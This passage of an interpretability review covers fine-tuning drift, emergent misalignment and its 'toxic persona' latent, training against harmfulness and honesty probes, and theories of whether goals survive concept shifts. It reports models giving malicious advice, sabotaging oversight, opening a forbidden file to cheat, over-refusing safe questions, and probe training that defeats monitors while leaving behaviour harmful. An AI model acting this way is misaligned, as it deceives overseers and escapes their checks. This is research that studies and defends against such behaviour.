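Fine-tuning can also disturb some parts of a model much more than others. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy held steady when the unknown facts were left out, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

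To find out which old facts suffer, the team taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate groups had names in which one or two pieces came from the codes. Before fine-tuning, the team measured how similar the activations for each kind of name were to those for real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of one kind and tested it on real places it had known:

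| Invented places | Cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Names made from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million places, the model lost 39 points when the places had realistic names and about 4 when they had random codes. If the model were simply running out of capacity, both should have caused large losses.

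The activations for the real places moved in a similar pattern. At layer 14, the cloud drift rose to about 5% in every condition while the model learned the question format. It then stayed there when the new places had random codes but rose to about 11% when they had realistic names.

It also stayed near 5% with realistic names when the team used *self-distillation*, which penalises the model for departing from the predictions of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. In the first experiment, this method cut the accuracy loss from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

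Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that looks up an answer by the activation for its subject. Let $k_j$ be the activation for a new subject and $k_h$ the activation for an old one. When the model learns the new fact, the score of any possible answer for the old subject changes by

$$\eta \times (\text{a term for the answers}) \times (k_j \cdot k_h)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan toward Greece, in proportion to how similar the two activations are. The formula gets the order of the four groups right but not the sizes. The cosine for realistic names is 1.6 times that for codes, while the accuracy lost is about five times as large. The team claims only the order.

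The 5% and 11% figures measure how much the cloud moved, so they don't show whether the direction for a concept such as "city" rotated. In the toy example, the direction made a quarter turn while the cloud drifted 2%, and a harmless shift could produce a much larger drift. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that the model may still store some of the lost facts but fail to recall them.

A general penalty on weight changes didn't help much. With realistic names, the model still lost about 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to stop it learning the new facts. More selective penalties may do better. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises only changes within the dominant directions of each weight matrix, which are not the same as concept directions. Trained this way on mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B lost an average of 0.67 points across unrelated tests, compared with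 1.42 for ordinary fine-tuning, and its activations stayed closer to their original arrangement.

A developer who checks for drift only on ordinary text could miss drift in the concept he is monitoring. Suppose he fine-tunes a model on bluffing games and relies on a probe for deceit. Bluffing is close to deceit, so he should expect the deceit direction to move more than the average drift on ordinary text suggests. This extrapolates from findings about place names, but he can test it by running the old probe on labelled examples of deceit after fine-tuning.

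### Concepts that only looked new

Fine-tuning might also add concepts that the base model never had. Researchers can look for these with a crosscoder that covers a base model and its chat version instead of several checkpoints. If a latent's direction in the base model has a length near zero, the concept seems to be new. The usual score is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert,\, \lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

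which is 0.5 for a latent with equal lengths in both models and 1 for one that exists only in the chat model.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder of this kind on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the standard L1 penalty, 3,176 latents scored above 0.9 and appeared to exist only in the chat model. Most failed the team's tests for being specific to that model. The penalty, which also causes absorption in ordinary dictionaries, made shared concepts look new in two ways.

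The team calls one of them *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Giving the latent a base direction of length 0.1 would reduce the squared error by 0.01, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ per unit of length it would add a penalty of 0.05, so training sets the length to zero. The crosscoder then shows the concept as absent from the base model, although it is weakly present there.

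The other is *latent decoupling*, which can happen even if the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with an activity of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. The crosscoder could instead use two latents that are active on the same inputs, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the chat model. Each has a penalty of 1, so the total is again 2, and training doesn't favor the shared latent. The team found pairs like this whose directions were identical. Although the concept hadn't changed, someone reading the scores would conclude that chat training had removed one concept and added another.

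To catch these errors, the team took each supposedly new latent and calculated how much of its chat direction, $\beta$, best fits each model's activations:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. The ratio was also computed separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. The concept appears in the missed part in cases of shrinkage and in the reconstruction in cases of decoupling.

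To fix this, the team replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents in each batch. A decoupled pair takes up two of these places where a shared latent takes up one, so training favours the shared latent. BatchTopK also doesn't penalise the length of a direction. The resulting crosscoder showed almost no sign of either error and found more latents that were truly specific to the chat model. These respond to false information, personal questions and several grounds for refusal, among other things.

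Chat training therefore seems to add some concepts, at least at the one layer of the one small model that the team studied. But if a crosscoder with an L1 penalty indicates that an old concept has disappeared, the concept may still be there, with the same direction as before, so anyone using a probe for that concept should run it again before replacing it.

### An old persona with a new role

The clearest case of a concept changing its influence comes from research on *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training the model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o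 suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not cause misalignment.

The OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, using text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity on a set of test questions had risen most. They then steered the model with each latent and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

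One of the ten latents, which the team named "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Steering the original GPT-4o along its direction made the model misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models the opposite way suppressed their misalignment. The latent was active in every misaligned model the team examined. Its activity could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before a model's answers showed any problem.

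The original model responded to the direction before any training on bad advice, so fine-tuning can't have created it. Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. They argue that such a sparse signal could hardly teach a new character, so training probably uses one the model already has. The change was also easy to reverse. Training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment in a model that had been trained on insecure code.

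Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

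The evidence is weakened by OpenAI's use of a fixed dictionary built from pre-training text, which could reveal old concepts with new roles but had no latent for anything that fine-tuning might have added. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) guards against a related problem, that researchers might derive the persona from a model that is already misaligned. It extracts a persona subspace before any misaligned model exists and compares that subspace's effects with those of random subspaces of the same size.

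It is also unclear whether fine-tuning simply gives more weight to a harmful persona or damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to answer as each persona the way the base model did. If the assistant still became harmful, misalignment would not require the other personas to collapse.

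It is also unclear how far all this applies to ordinary training. Wang and colleagues tested models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

If the personas do stay intact, this kind of drift can be the most dangerous even though an outsider's probe keeps working. A probe for the toxic persona would detect the same thing before and after fine-tuning, so a developer could use it as an alarm. But if he only tested whether the probe still classified labelled texts correctly, it would pass even if the model's behaviour had changed completely. He also has to track how active the concept is on ordinary questions and what happens when he steers along its direction. He could rely on the old direction here partly because the training didn't reward the model for changing what a probe measures. That is no longer true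 once a probe becomes the training target.

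## Training a model toward a concept read from its own activations

A developer who can read a concept from a model's activations can also train the model on that reading. For example, if a probe for harmfulness gives a reply a high score, training changes the weights to lower that score. The goal of harmless replies then depends entirely on the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning moves concepts as a side effect, but this training directly targets the probe's score.

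People disagree about whether developers should train models this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that they never should, because the training could stop a model from setting off auditing tools without improving its behavior. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replies that both the benefits and the danger to those tools deserve more experiments.

### A probe as the only teacher

In September 2026, Libon and colleagues from ETH Zurich and Tübingen ran such an experiment, described in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. For harmfulness they used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its tendency to refuse. Both comply with most harmful requests. For honesty they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

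For harmfulness, the team took 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from BeaverTails, a public dataset with human safety labels. They ran these replies through the model and fitted a linear probe to the activations at layer 19. For honesty, they used labelled honest and deceptive answers from the Liars' Bench collection, and used activations from 16 layers instead of one.

At each training step, the model wrote its own replies to 16 prompts, and the probe gave every token a score $z$, with positive scores meaning harmful. Training then adjusted a small set of added weights to lower

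$$L = \text{average of } \max(0,\; 1 + z) \;+\; \beta \, \text{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the first term before averaging, and a token at $-1$ or below adds nothing. The second term penalizes the trained model for departing from the base model's predictions on ordinary requests, and neither term describes a good reply. The second term's weight $\beta$ was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two.

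In the *frozen* condition, the first probe scored every reply throughout training. In the *continuously updated* condition, the team ran the same labelled replies through the changed model after every step and adjusted the probe to fit the new activations. They also tried nonlinear probes and sets of 16 probes, where a token counted as harmful if any probe in the set flagged it.

### Frozen and updated probes

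With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of replies to 100 harmful requests stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores replies from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell much further with updated probes.

The team picked the least harmful version of each model that kept at least 95% of its score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They then tried these versions on 40 new requests:

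| Training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09 on the same requests. Fitting a new probe after every step worked about as well as updating the old one.

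The team measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Before training, Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting its stated belief on 47% of 100 prompts. This rose to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones, all with updating. These figures are probably a little too high, because the team chose the best version of each model using the same 100 prompts. With so few prompts, the differences between the three probe setups could also be due to chance.

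The gain is still impressive because the labelled examples came from a different setting. Liars' Bench prompts contain instructions to deceive, whereas a typical MASK prompt is a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen3 responded by inventing suppressed records and whistleblowers, while the version trained with 16 nonlinear probes replied that the evidence for the animal was overwhelming.

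### What the models wrote instead

In the models trained with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful requests, although people usually expect a safe model to refuse. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies, such as a program with a placeholder in place of the harmful code, appeared to comply but contained nothing usable.

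Many of the rest were broken text, especially from Mistral. A request for a strategy for posting fake reviews produced a numbered list with no items. The grader gives broken text low scores, so Mistral's 0.01 partly measures how often the model failed to answer coherently. The damage seems mostly limited to harmful requests, because the models kept their test scores and refused at most 6% of safe questions that sound dangerous. Replies in the honesty runs stayed coherent and relevant.

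The probe loss helps explain these results. It is zero for any token that scores $-1$ or below, whether the token belongs to a refusal, a recipe or gibberish. Training against a concept like harmfulness penalizes what the model should avoid but doesn't specify what it should produce instead. This would be true even with a perfect harmfulness probe, so the problem is separate from whether the probe keeps working.

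### A pointer that failed while the concept survived

To find out whether the concept was still there after training, Libon and colleagues fitted fresh probes and measured their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(z_{\text{harmful}} > z_{\text{harmless}})$$

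A probe's AUROC is 0.5 on average if it guesses at random, and 1 if it scores every harmful reply above every harmless one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful replies scores of 5, 3 and 1, and two harmless replies scores of 2 and 0. The harmful reply scores higher in five of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Subtracting 10 from every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But an alarm that goes off above 0 would no longer catch any of the three harmful replies, all of which it caught before.

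The models trained on a frozen linear probe changed in a similar way. Activations for harmful and harmless replies moved in the same direction until both groups were on the harmless side of the old boundary. A fresh linear probe could still separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The models also still wrote harmful replies, so the frozen probe had failed as a pointer to harmfulness without an ontology shift.

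The penalty for departing from the base model doesn't prevent this, because it applies to predictions on ordinary requests, and later layers can adapt to shifted activations without changing those predictions.

Updating the probe makes such a shift useless. Suppose harmful replies average a score of 2 and harmless ones $-2$, and training lowers every score by 4. Harmful replies now average $-2$, which incurs no penalty, and harmless ones $-6$. Refitting the probe puts the boundary back halfway between the two groups, which returns harmful replies to 2. The model can then lastingly reduce the loss only by writing replies whose activations resemble those of the harmless examples. By the end of training, some of the updated probes had turned about 90 degrees from their original direction to keep tracking the concept.

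After training with updated probes, fresh probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, nearly the same as before. These results are for the best layer, on the same kind of text as the probes' training examples. On MASK, a probe fitted to Liars' Bench had an AUROC of 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training did little harm there, but the probe was already too inaccurate for an auditor to rely on.

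An unchanged AUROC also doesn't prove that the concept is unchanged, because two probes can each misrank a different 12% of pairs. The harmfulness results are more convincing because fresh probes stayed within 0.06 of their original AUROC on three other collections of text.

Ordinary training can also make a probe a less accurate measure of its concept, even when the probe isn't a training target. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe for whether the answer to a problem can be derived, with positive scores meaning that it can. After reinforcement learning, in the ten runs from one base model where honesty collapsed, problems without a derivable answer averaged between +2 and +13, so the probe tended to class them as derivable. Derivable problems averaged between +22 and +27, so the original probe still separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Raising the cutoff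 from 0 to a value between the two groups would have corrected most of the errors.

A higher cutoff is not always enough. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a coding task lowered a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting the probe raised it only to 0.792. This comparison can't distinguish a rotated direction from lost information.

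### Labels outside the network

The frozen and updated conditions started from the same labelled replies. The frozen condition fitted the probe to the labels once and kept the resulting vector as the goal, while the updated condition refitted the probe after every step. The human labels in BeaverTails stay the same however the network encodes the replies, so they gave the probe a fixed reference that the activations couldn't provide and kept the goal tied to harmfulness.

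The goal therefore can't be more precise than the labels. As with honest and honest-sounding statements, refitting a probe on the same replies can't separate harmfulness from something that always accompanies it in those replies. The labels also don't help with kinds of harm missing from the 1,500 examples. For a more capable model, people may be unable to reliably label the cases that matter most.

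The labels affect the model only during training, and further training can undo their effect. Libon and colleagues trained their finished models further on 400 harmless conversations. The harmfulness score of the Llama trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. The team suggests that further training may override the small set of added weights, but they haven't tested this. A developer who wants to keep such a goal would at least have to repeat the probe training after each round of fine-tuning.

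The labels don't have to come from people. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did, so the classifier could learn to detect drains instead. It was right only 33% of the time on the hardest combination of lung condition and drain presence.

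The team fitted a sparse autoencoder to the image network's activations and asked a language model which latents seemed to respond to tubes. They used those latents to sort images by whether they showed a drain, estimated the matching directions, and penalised the classifier for depending on them. Some versions did as well as or better than a classifier trained on balanced data, which scored 56%, though the test had only 25 patients per combination, so the exact figures are uncertain. The approach worked without human drain labels for finding the directions, but it relied on the language model's judgement, which came from outside the network being trained.

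### Probes that read a frozen copy

Another way to keep a probe working is to leave the network it reads unchanged. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Like Fel and colleagues, they work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods.

Their labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which extracted factual claims from Gemma's long answers and checked them with web search. The team then trained small probes to reproduce these labels. One probe finds claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning uses these scores, multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, as rewards.

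During training, the model writes a correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text, and the reward probes score the frozen copy's activations. A given text therefore gets the same score however much the trained model's own activations change, and the model can increase its reward only by writing something different.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma when it picked the best of 32 drafts for each correction. The reduction has three parts:

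- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from corrections and retractions that resolved a false claim.

So most of the gain requires the monitoring probes to keep running when people use the model. Some of it requires no training, since the original Gemma with the same monitor and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The 10 points are the best measure of the effect of training alone. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so the 10 points didn't come from saying less.

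The main practical gain was lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, whereas the team estimates that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also outperformed Gemma's written ratings. When the team used each method to choose among 256 of the original model's corrections, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about accuracy that its written ratings don't reflect.

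When used to choose the best draft, the reward probes had almost the same success rate reading the trained model's activations as reading the frozen copy's. This suggests the probes still tracked the concept after training, although success rate is a less direct test than the old probes' AUROC on fixed examples. Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the final results, so any systematic error in its judgements would affect both. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

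A frozen copy, like a transferred probe, can only score distinctions that the old network represents. If the trained model became much more capable, it might write false claims that the copy's activations don't mark as false. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that their model had learned to evade the probes, but they say this could change with more training.

### Two ways to lower a score

These studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which design protects a pointer. Fel and colleagues made a closer comparison by rerunning the harmfulness experiment on Mistral and Llama with both approaches.

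Training can lower a model's average score by making harmful replies rarer, or by lowering the scores of the same replies, which leaves the model just as harmful. Suppose a model writes a harmful reply 60% of the time, with a score of 2, and a harmless one otherwise, with a score of $-2$. The average score is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.4$. If harmful replies fall to 10%, the average falls to $0.1 \times 2 - 0.9 \times 2 = -1.6$. If the replies stay the same but every score drops by 2, the average also falls to $-1.6$.

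When training adjusts the activations directly through the probe, as in the study by Libon and colleagues, both changes lower the loss. When the score serves only as a reward, training makes well-scored replies more likely. The activations may still shift as the weights change, but training doesn't push them toward a lower score for the same text. If the activations are read from a frozen copy of the model, the score for a given text can't change.

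The table compares the original models with the best versions from each approach. The last column gives the AUROC of the harmfulness probe from before training, which the team applied unchanged to each model's activations:

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe questions answered | Old probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, loss through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
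| Mistral, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, none | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, loss through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The frozen-copy reward protected the old probe and reduced harm further, but also made the models refuse more safe questions. Mistral's 80% was the lowest share the team allowed when choosing versions, so its harmfulness of 0.01 depends partly on that limit.

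The result also adds to the ETH and Tübingen account of the frozen probe's failure. When training in the rerun went through the probe, the old probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 steps, whether or not the team refitted the probe used for training. A uniform shift in the activations would have left the AUROC unchanged. The old probe had therefore become worse at ranking replies, and moving its cutoff would not have repaired it. A fresh linear probe recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, so here too the old probe failed while the concept stayed readable.

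The two approaches in the table also use different kinds of direction, which could explain part of the gap. The team tested this by using the original type of probe as a reward, and its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They also added a loss through the old probe to a method that had previously left it mostly intact. The old probe's AUROC then dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one training run, but the results were consistent across all these comparisons.

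An experiment on cheating, with three runs per method, gave a similar result. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target, which was also written in a file that the instructions told it not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%. Every version that used a probe or a mean difference for the forbidden step nearly eliminated this behavior. The old probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training went through the probe, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other versions. Refitting the probe restored its accuracy to at least 0.97 in every case.

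A concept direction can rotate a long way while an old probe for it keeps working, so the angle alone isn't enough to determine whether a probe still works. With the frozen-copy reward, the mean difference between harmful and harmless replies in Mistral turned by about 50 degrees, but the old probe's AUROC only fell to 0.84. Suppose the mean difference was $(2, 0)$ and training changes it to $(2, 2.4)$, a turn of 50 degrees. The gap between the groups along the first axis, which the probe reads, is still 2. If the difference had kept its length while turning, that gap would have shrunk to about 1.3.

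Both approaches got worse with longer training. After 400 steps of training through the probe, the old probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually scored harmless replies as more harmful than harmful ones. Newly trained linear probes still reached 0.83 or more. With the frozen-copy reward, the replies deteriorated into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless.

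## What the findings imply for goals tied to internal concepts

When people outside a system tie a goal to a probe or a latent, they can test the link and refit it. But much of the worry about ontology shifts is about a system that pursues a goal defined in its own concepts while it becomes far more capable. The experiments on splitting, convergence and drift don't test such a system, so people argue about this case largely from theory. They disagree mostly about whether concepts come from the world, from the system's own workings, or from the same training that gave the system its goals.

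### Concepts that the world imposes

On the natural abstraction view, which John Wentworth has done most to develop, some summaries of the world's details are better than others for anyone who wants to predict it. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is almost the same whichever chunk you measure, and once you know it, the details of one chunk do practically nothing more to help you predict a distant one. A system that predicts one part of the gas from another will therefore need something like temperature, whatever its design. If the things people care about resemble temperature in this respect, a capable system will have concepts for them, and a goal stated in human terms will have something to refer to.

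Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this claim. A "latent" in their paper is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model, not an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who both model two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The agents make the same predictions about these parts but may explain them with different latents, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. Each agent's latent must account for everything that connects the two parts, a condition called *mediation*:

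$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his could work out the value of hers. She can have it, for every latent Bob might use, exactly when hers also meets a *redundancy* condition. Either part of the world must be enough, by itself, to determine it:

$$\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

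A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, and Alice's latent is the bicycle's colour. Each patch shows the colour, so if nothing else connects the patches, the colour is a natural latent. Bob may think in terms of paint batches instead. His concept has to explain why the patches match, so it has to contain the colour, and Alice's concept is a coarser version of his.

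No weaker condition would be enough, because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent. Once he knows $X_1$, $X_2$ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee must hold even then, so $X_1$ alone must determine her latent, and by the same argument so must $X_2$. The bias of a die fails this test if each part of the world is a single roll, since one roll gives little information about the bias. If each part is 500 rolls, both parts give nearly the same estimate, and the bias is close to natural.

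Few real concepts would meet the conditions exactly, so it matters that the theorem tolerates error. Let $H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B)$ be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's, measured in bits (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). Then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the two terms measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation and how far Alice's falls short of redundancy. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem then says that somebody who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can be uncertain about Carol's result by at most about 0.12 bits.

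This is the best argument that a goal could survive changes in the concepts it is tied to, but it doesn't apply to every goal. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if two parts of the world share some quantity that can be determined from either part alone, and are otherwise independent. Deceit fits this condition poorly, because most of the evidence doesn't reveal a good lie. If no single part of the evidence determines whether a statement is a lie, the redundancy condition isn't met and the guarantee doesn't hold.

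The agents must also make the same predictions, at least about the two parts in question. When a system learns something new, some of its predictions change, and the theorem doesn't cover concepts that depend on those predictions. In the example from the start, the four-square and five-square models predict different numbers of steps to cross the corridor. The theorem shows only that a translation exists. *Natural Latents* says the agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

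### Concepts that depend on the system

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* contains the best-known statement of the opposing view, that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives his reading of this view a 10% to 20% chance of being right, and says he isn't trying to state it as Yudkowsky would. If that reading is right, an AI that wanted to keep humans around would apply its own concept of "humans", and might replace people with something that fits the concept but takes fewer resources. Even a less extreme mismatch would be dangerous. If a faithful translation of a human concept is very long in the AI's internal language, a developer needs great precision to install it, and a strong optimiser will find the places where the translation is wrong.

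Yudkowsky's own reply, in the comments, makes a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. He expects an AI's concepts to match human ones to a noticeable degree where they serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the workings of the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which for a person depends on effort. An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

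On this account, the concepts that matter most to a goal are the ones least determined by the world. That is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guarantees a translation only for quantities that can be inferred from more than one part of the observable world. Those quantities probably include an electron's charge but may not include "appealing".

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a system which already recognises dogs probably wouldn't move to a stranger concept of dogs as it improved, because there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog. It argues that alien concepts are very likely in physics and mathematics, where people have replaced their own concepts many times since the ancient Greeks. They are also likely in specialised activities, because nobody would think of a "pawn" without chess, and a capable system may invent many activities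 that people haven't thought of. The two sources therefore disagree about physics, although the electrons Yudkowsky mentions were discovered long ago.

One commenter's answer to Yudkowsky seems strong. Human values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does human behaviour, so an AI that predicts people has to model what goes on inside them. To the AI, what a person finds easy is a fact about the environment like any other. Language models learn from text written by people, and such concepts help them predict it. This answers the worry that the AI will lack the human concept, but it doesn't establish that the AI will judge its plans by that concept rather than by one of its own.

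Existing experiments do little to settle whether concepts become less human-like as models grow more capable. Most test concepts such as first letters, verb endings, sentiment and harmfulness. Elcock and colleagues included corrigibility and self-awareness, but they measured how fine-tuning moved the directions for those concepts in models of up to 8 billion parameters, not how the concepts changed with capability.

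### Goals that training keeps attached

De Blanc's agent suffers a crisis because its utility function stays the same while its model changes. The research programme set out in *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes learned goals differently. A *shard* is a computation that steers behaviour in certain contexts, and when it leads to reward, training makes it more likely to act in similar contexts. The same training also shapes the concepts that the shard uses, so the shard and its concepts can develop together.

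Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, gives a deliberately specific story of how training could produce an AI that keeps valuing diamonds as it gets smarter. The network first acquires a concept of diamonds by learning about the world from large amounts of data. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds. The easiest change to the weights is probably to connect the existing concept to movement, in effect creating a rule such as "if a diamond is near, approach it". The trainers also swap in other objects and penalise the network for approaching them, so that the rule doesn't apply to shiny things in general.

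Later the network learns more advanced concepts, some of which could in principle replace the diamond concept. Because the diamond concept already leads to reward, each success strengthens the computations that use it, and a replacement would bring little extra reward. Turner calls this "job security" for the concept. Eventually the AI understands its own training and protects the concept deliberately, because losing it would mean fewer diamonds.

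During pre-training, Pythia-1B kept choosing the right verb more than 90% of the time while the latents behind its choices changed, presumably because training kept rewarding the right verb. If training also keeps rewarding a goal, the network may learn to produce the old behaviour from its new concepts without anyone translating the goal into them.

That protection lasts only while the reward continues, and it covers only the situations in which the network receives the reward. The Llama model with updated probes went back to giving harmful answers when it was trained on harmless conversations after the probe training. The reward also cannot separate a concept from something that always accompanies it, which is why Turner's trainers need the decoy objects.

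Turner also lists a sudden shift in concepts among his open questions. If the AI believes it is a robot and then learns that it is a program running across a server farm, it may no longer be clear what being "near" a diamond means. In a reply quoted in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he grants that the diamond shard may not form properly, and calls this a primary way the story could go wrong. His critic objects that only some of the AI's shards would concern diamonds, and sees no reason why reflection should favour those shards.

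Human experience can be read either way. Arbital's article on ontology identification points out that people who know a friend is made of atoms still don't feel about a cloud of atoms as they do about the friend, so their feelings haven't moved to the new model. But most people go on caring about their friends, because they keep the old concept alongside the new one and use whichever suits the occasion. The article predicts that a realistic AI would do something similar, thinking of wings when it designs an aeroplane and of atoms when it does chemistry. If so, many of its goals could stay attached to concepts it never gives up. It would face a crisis only where the different levels of description led to different actions.

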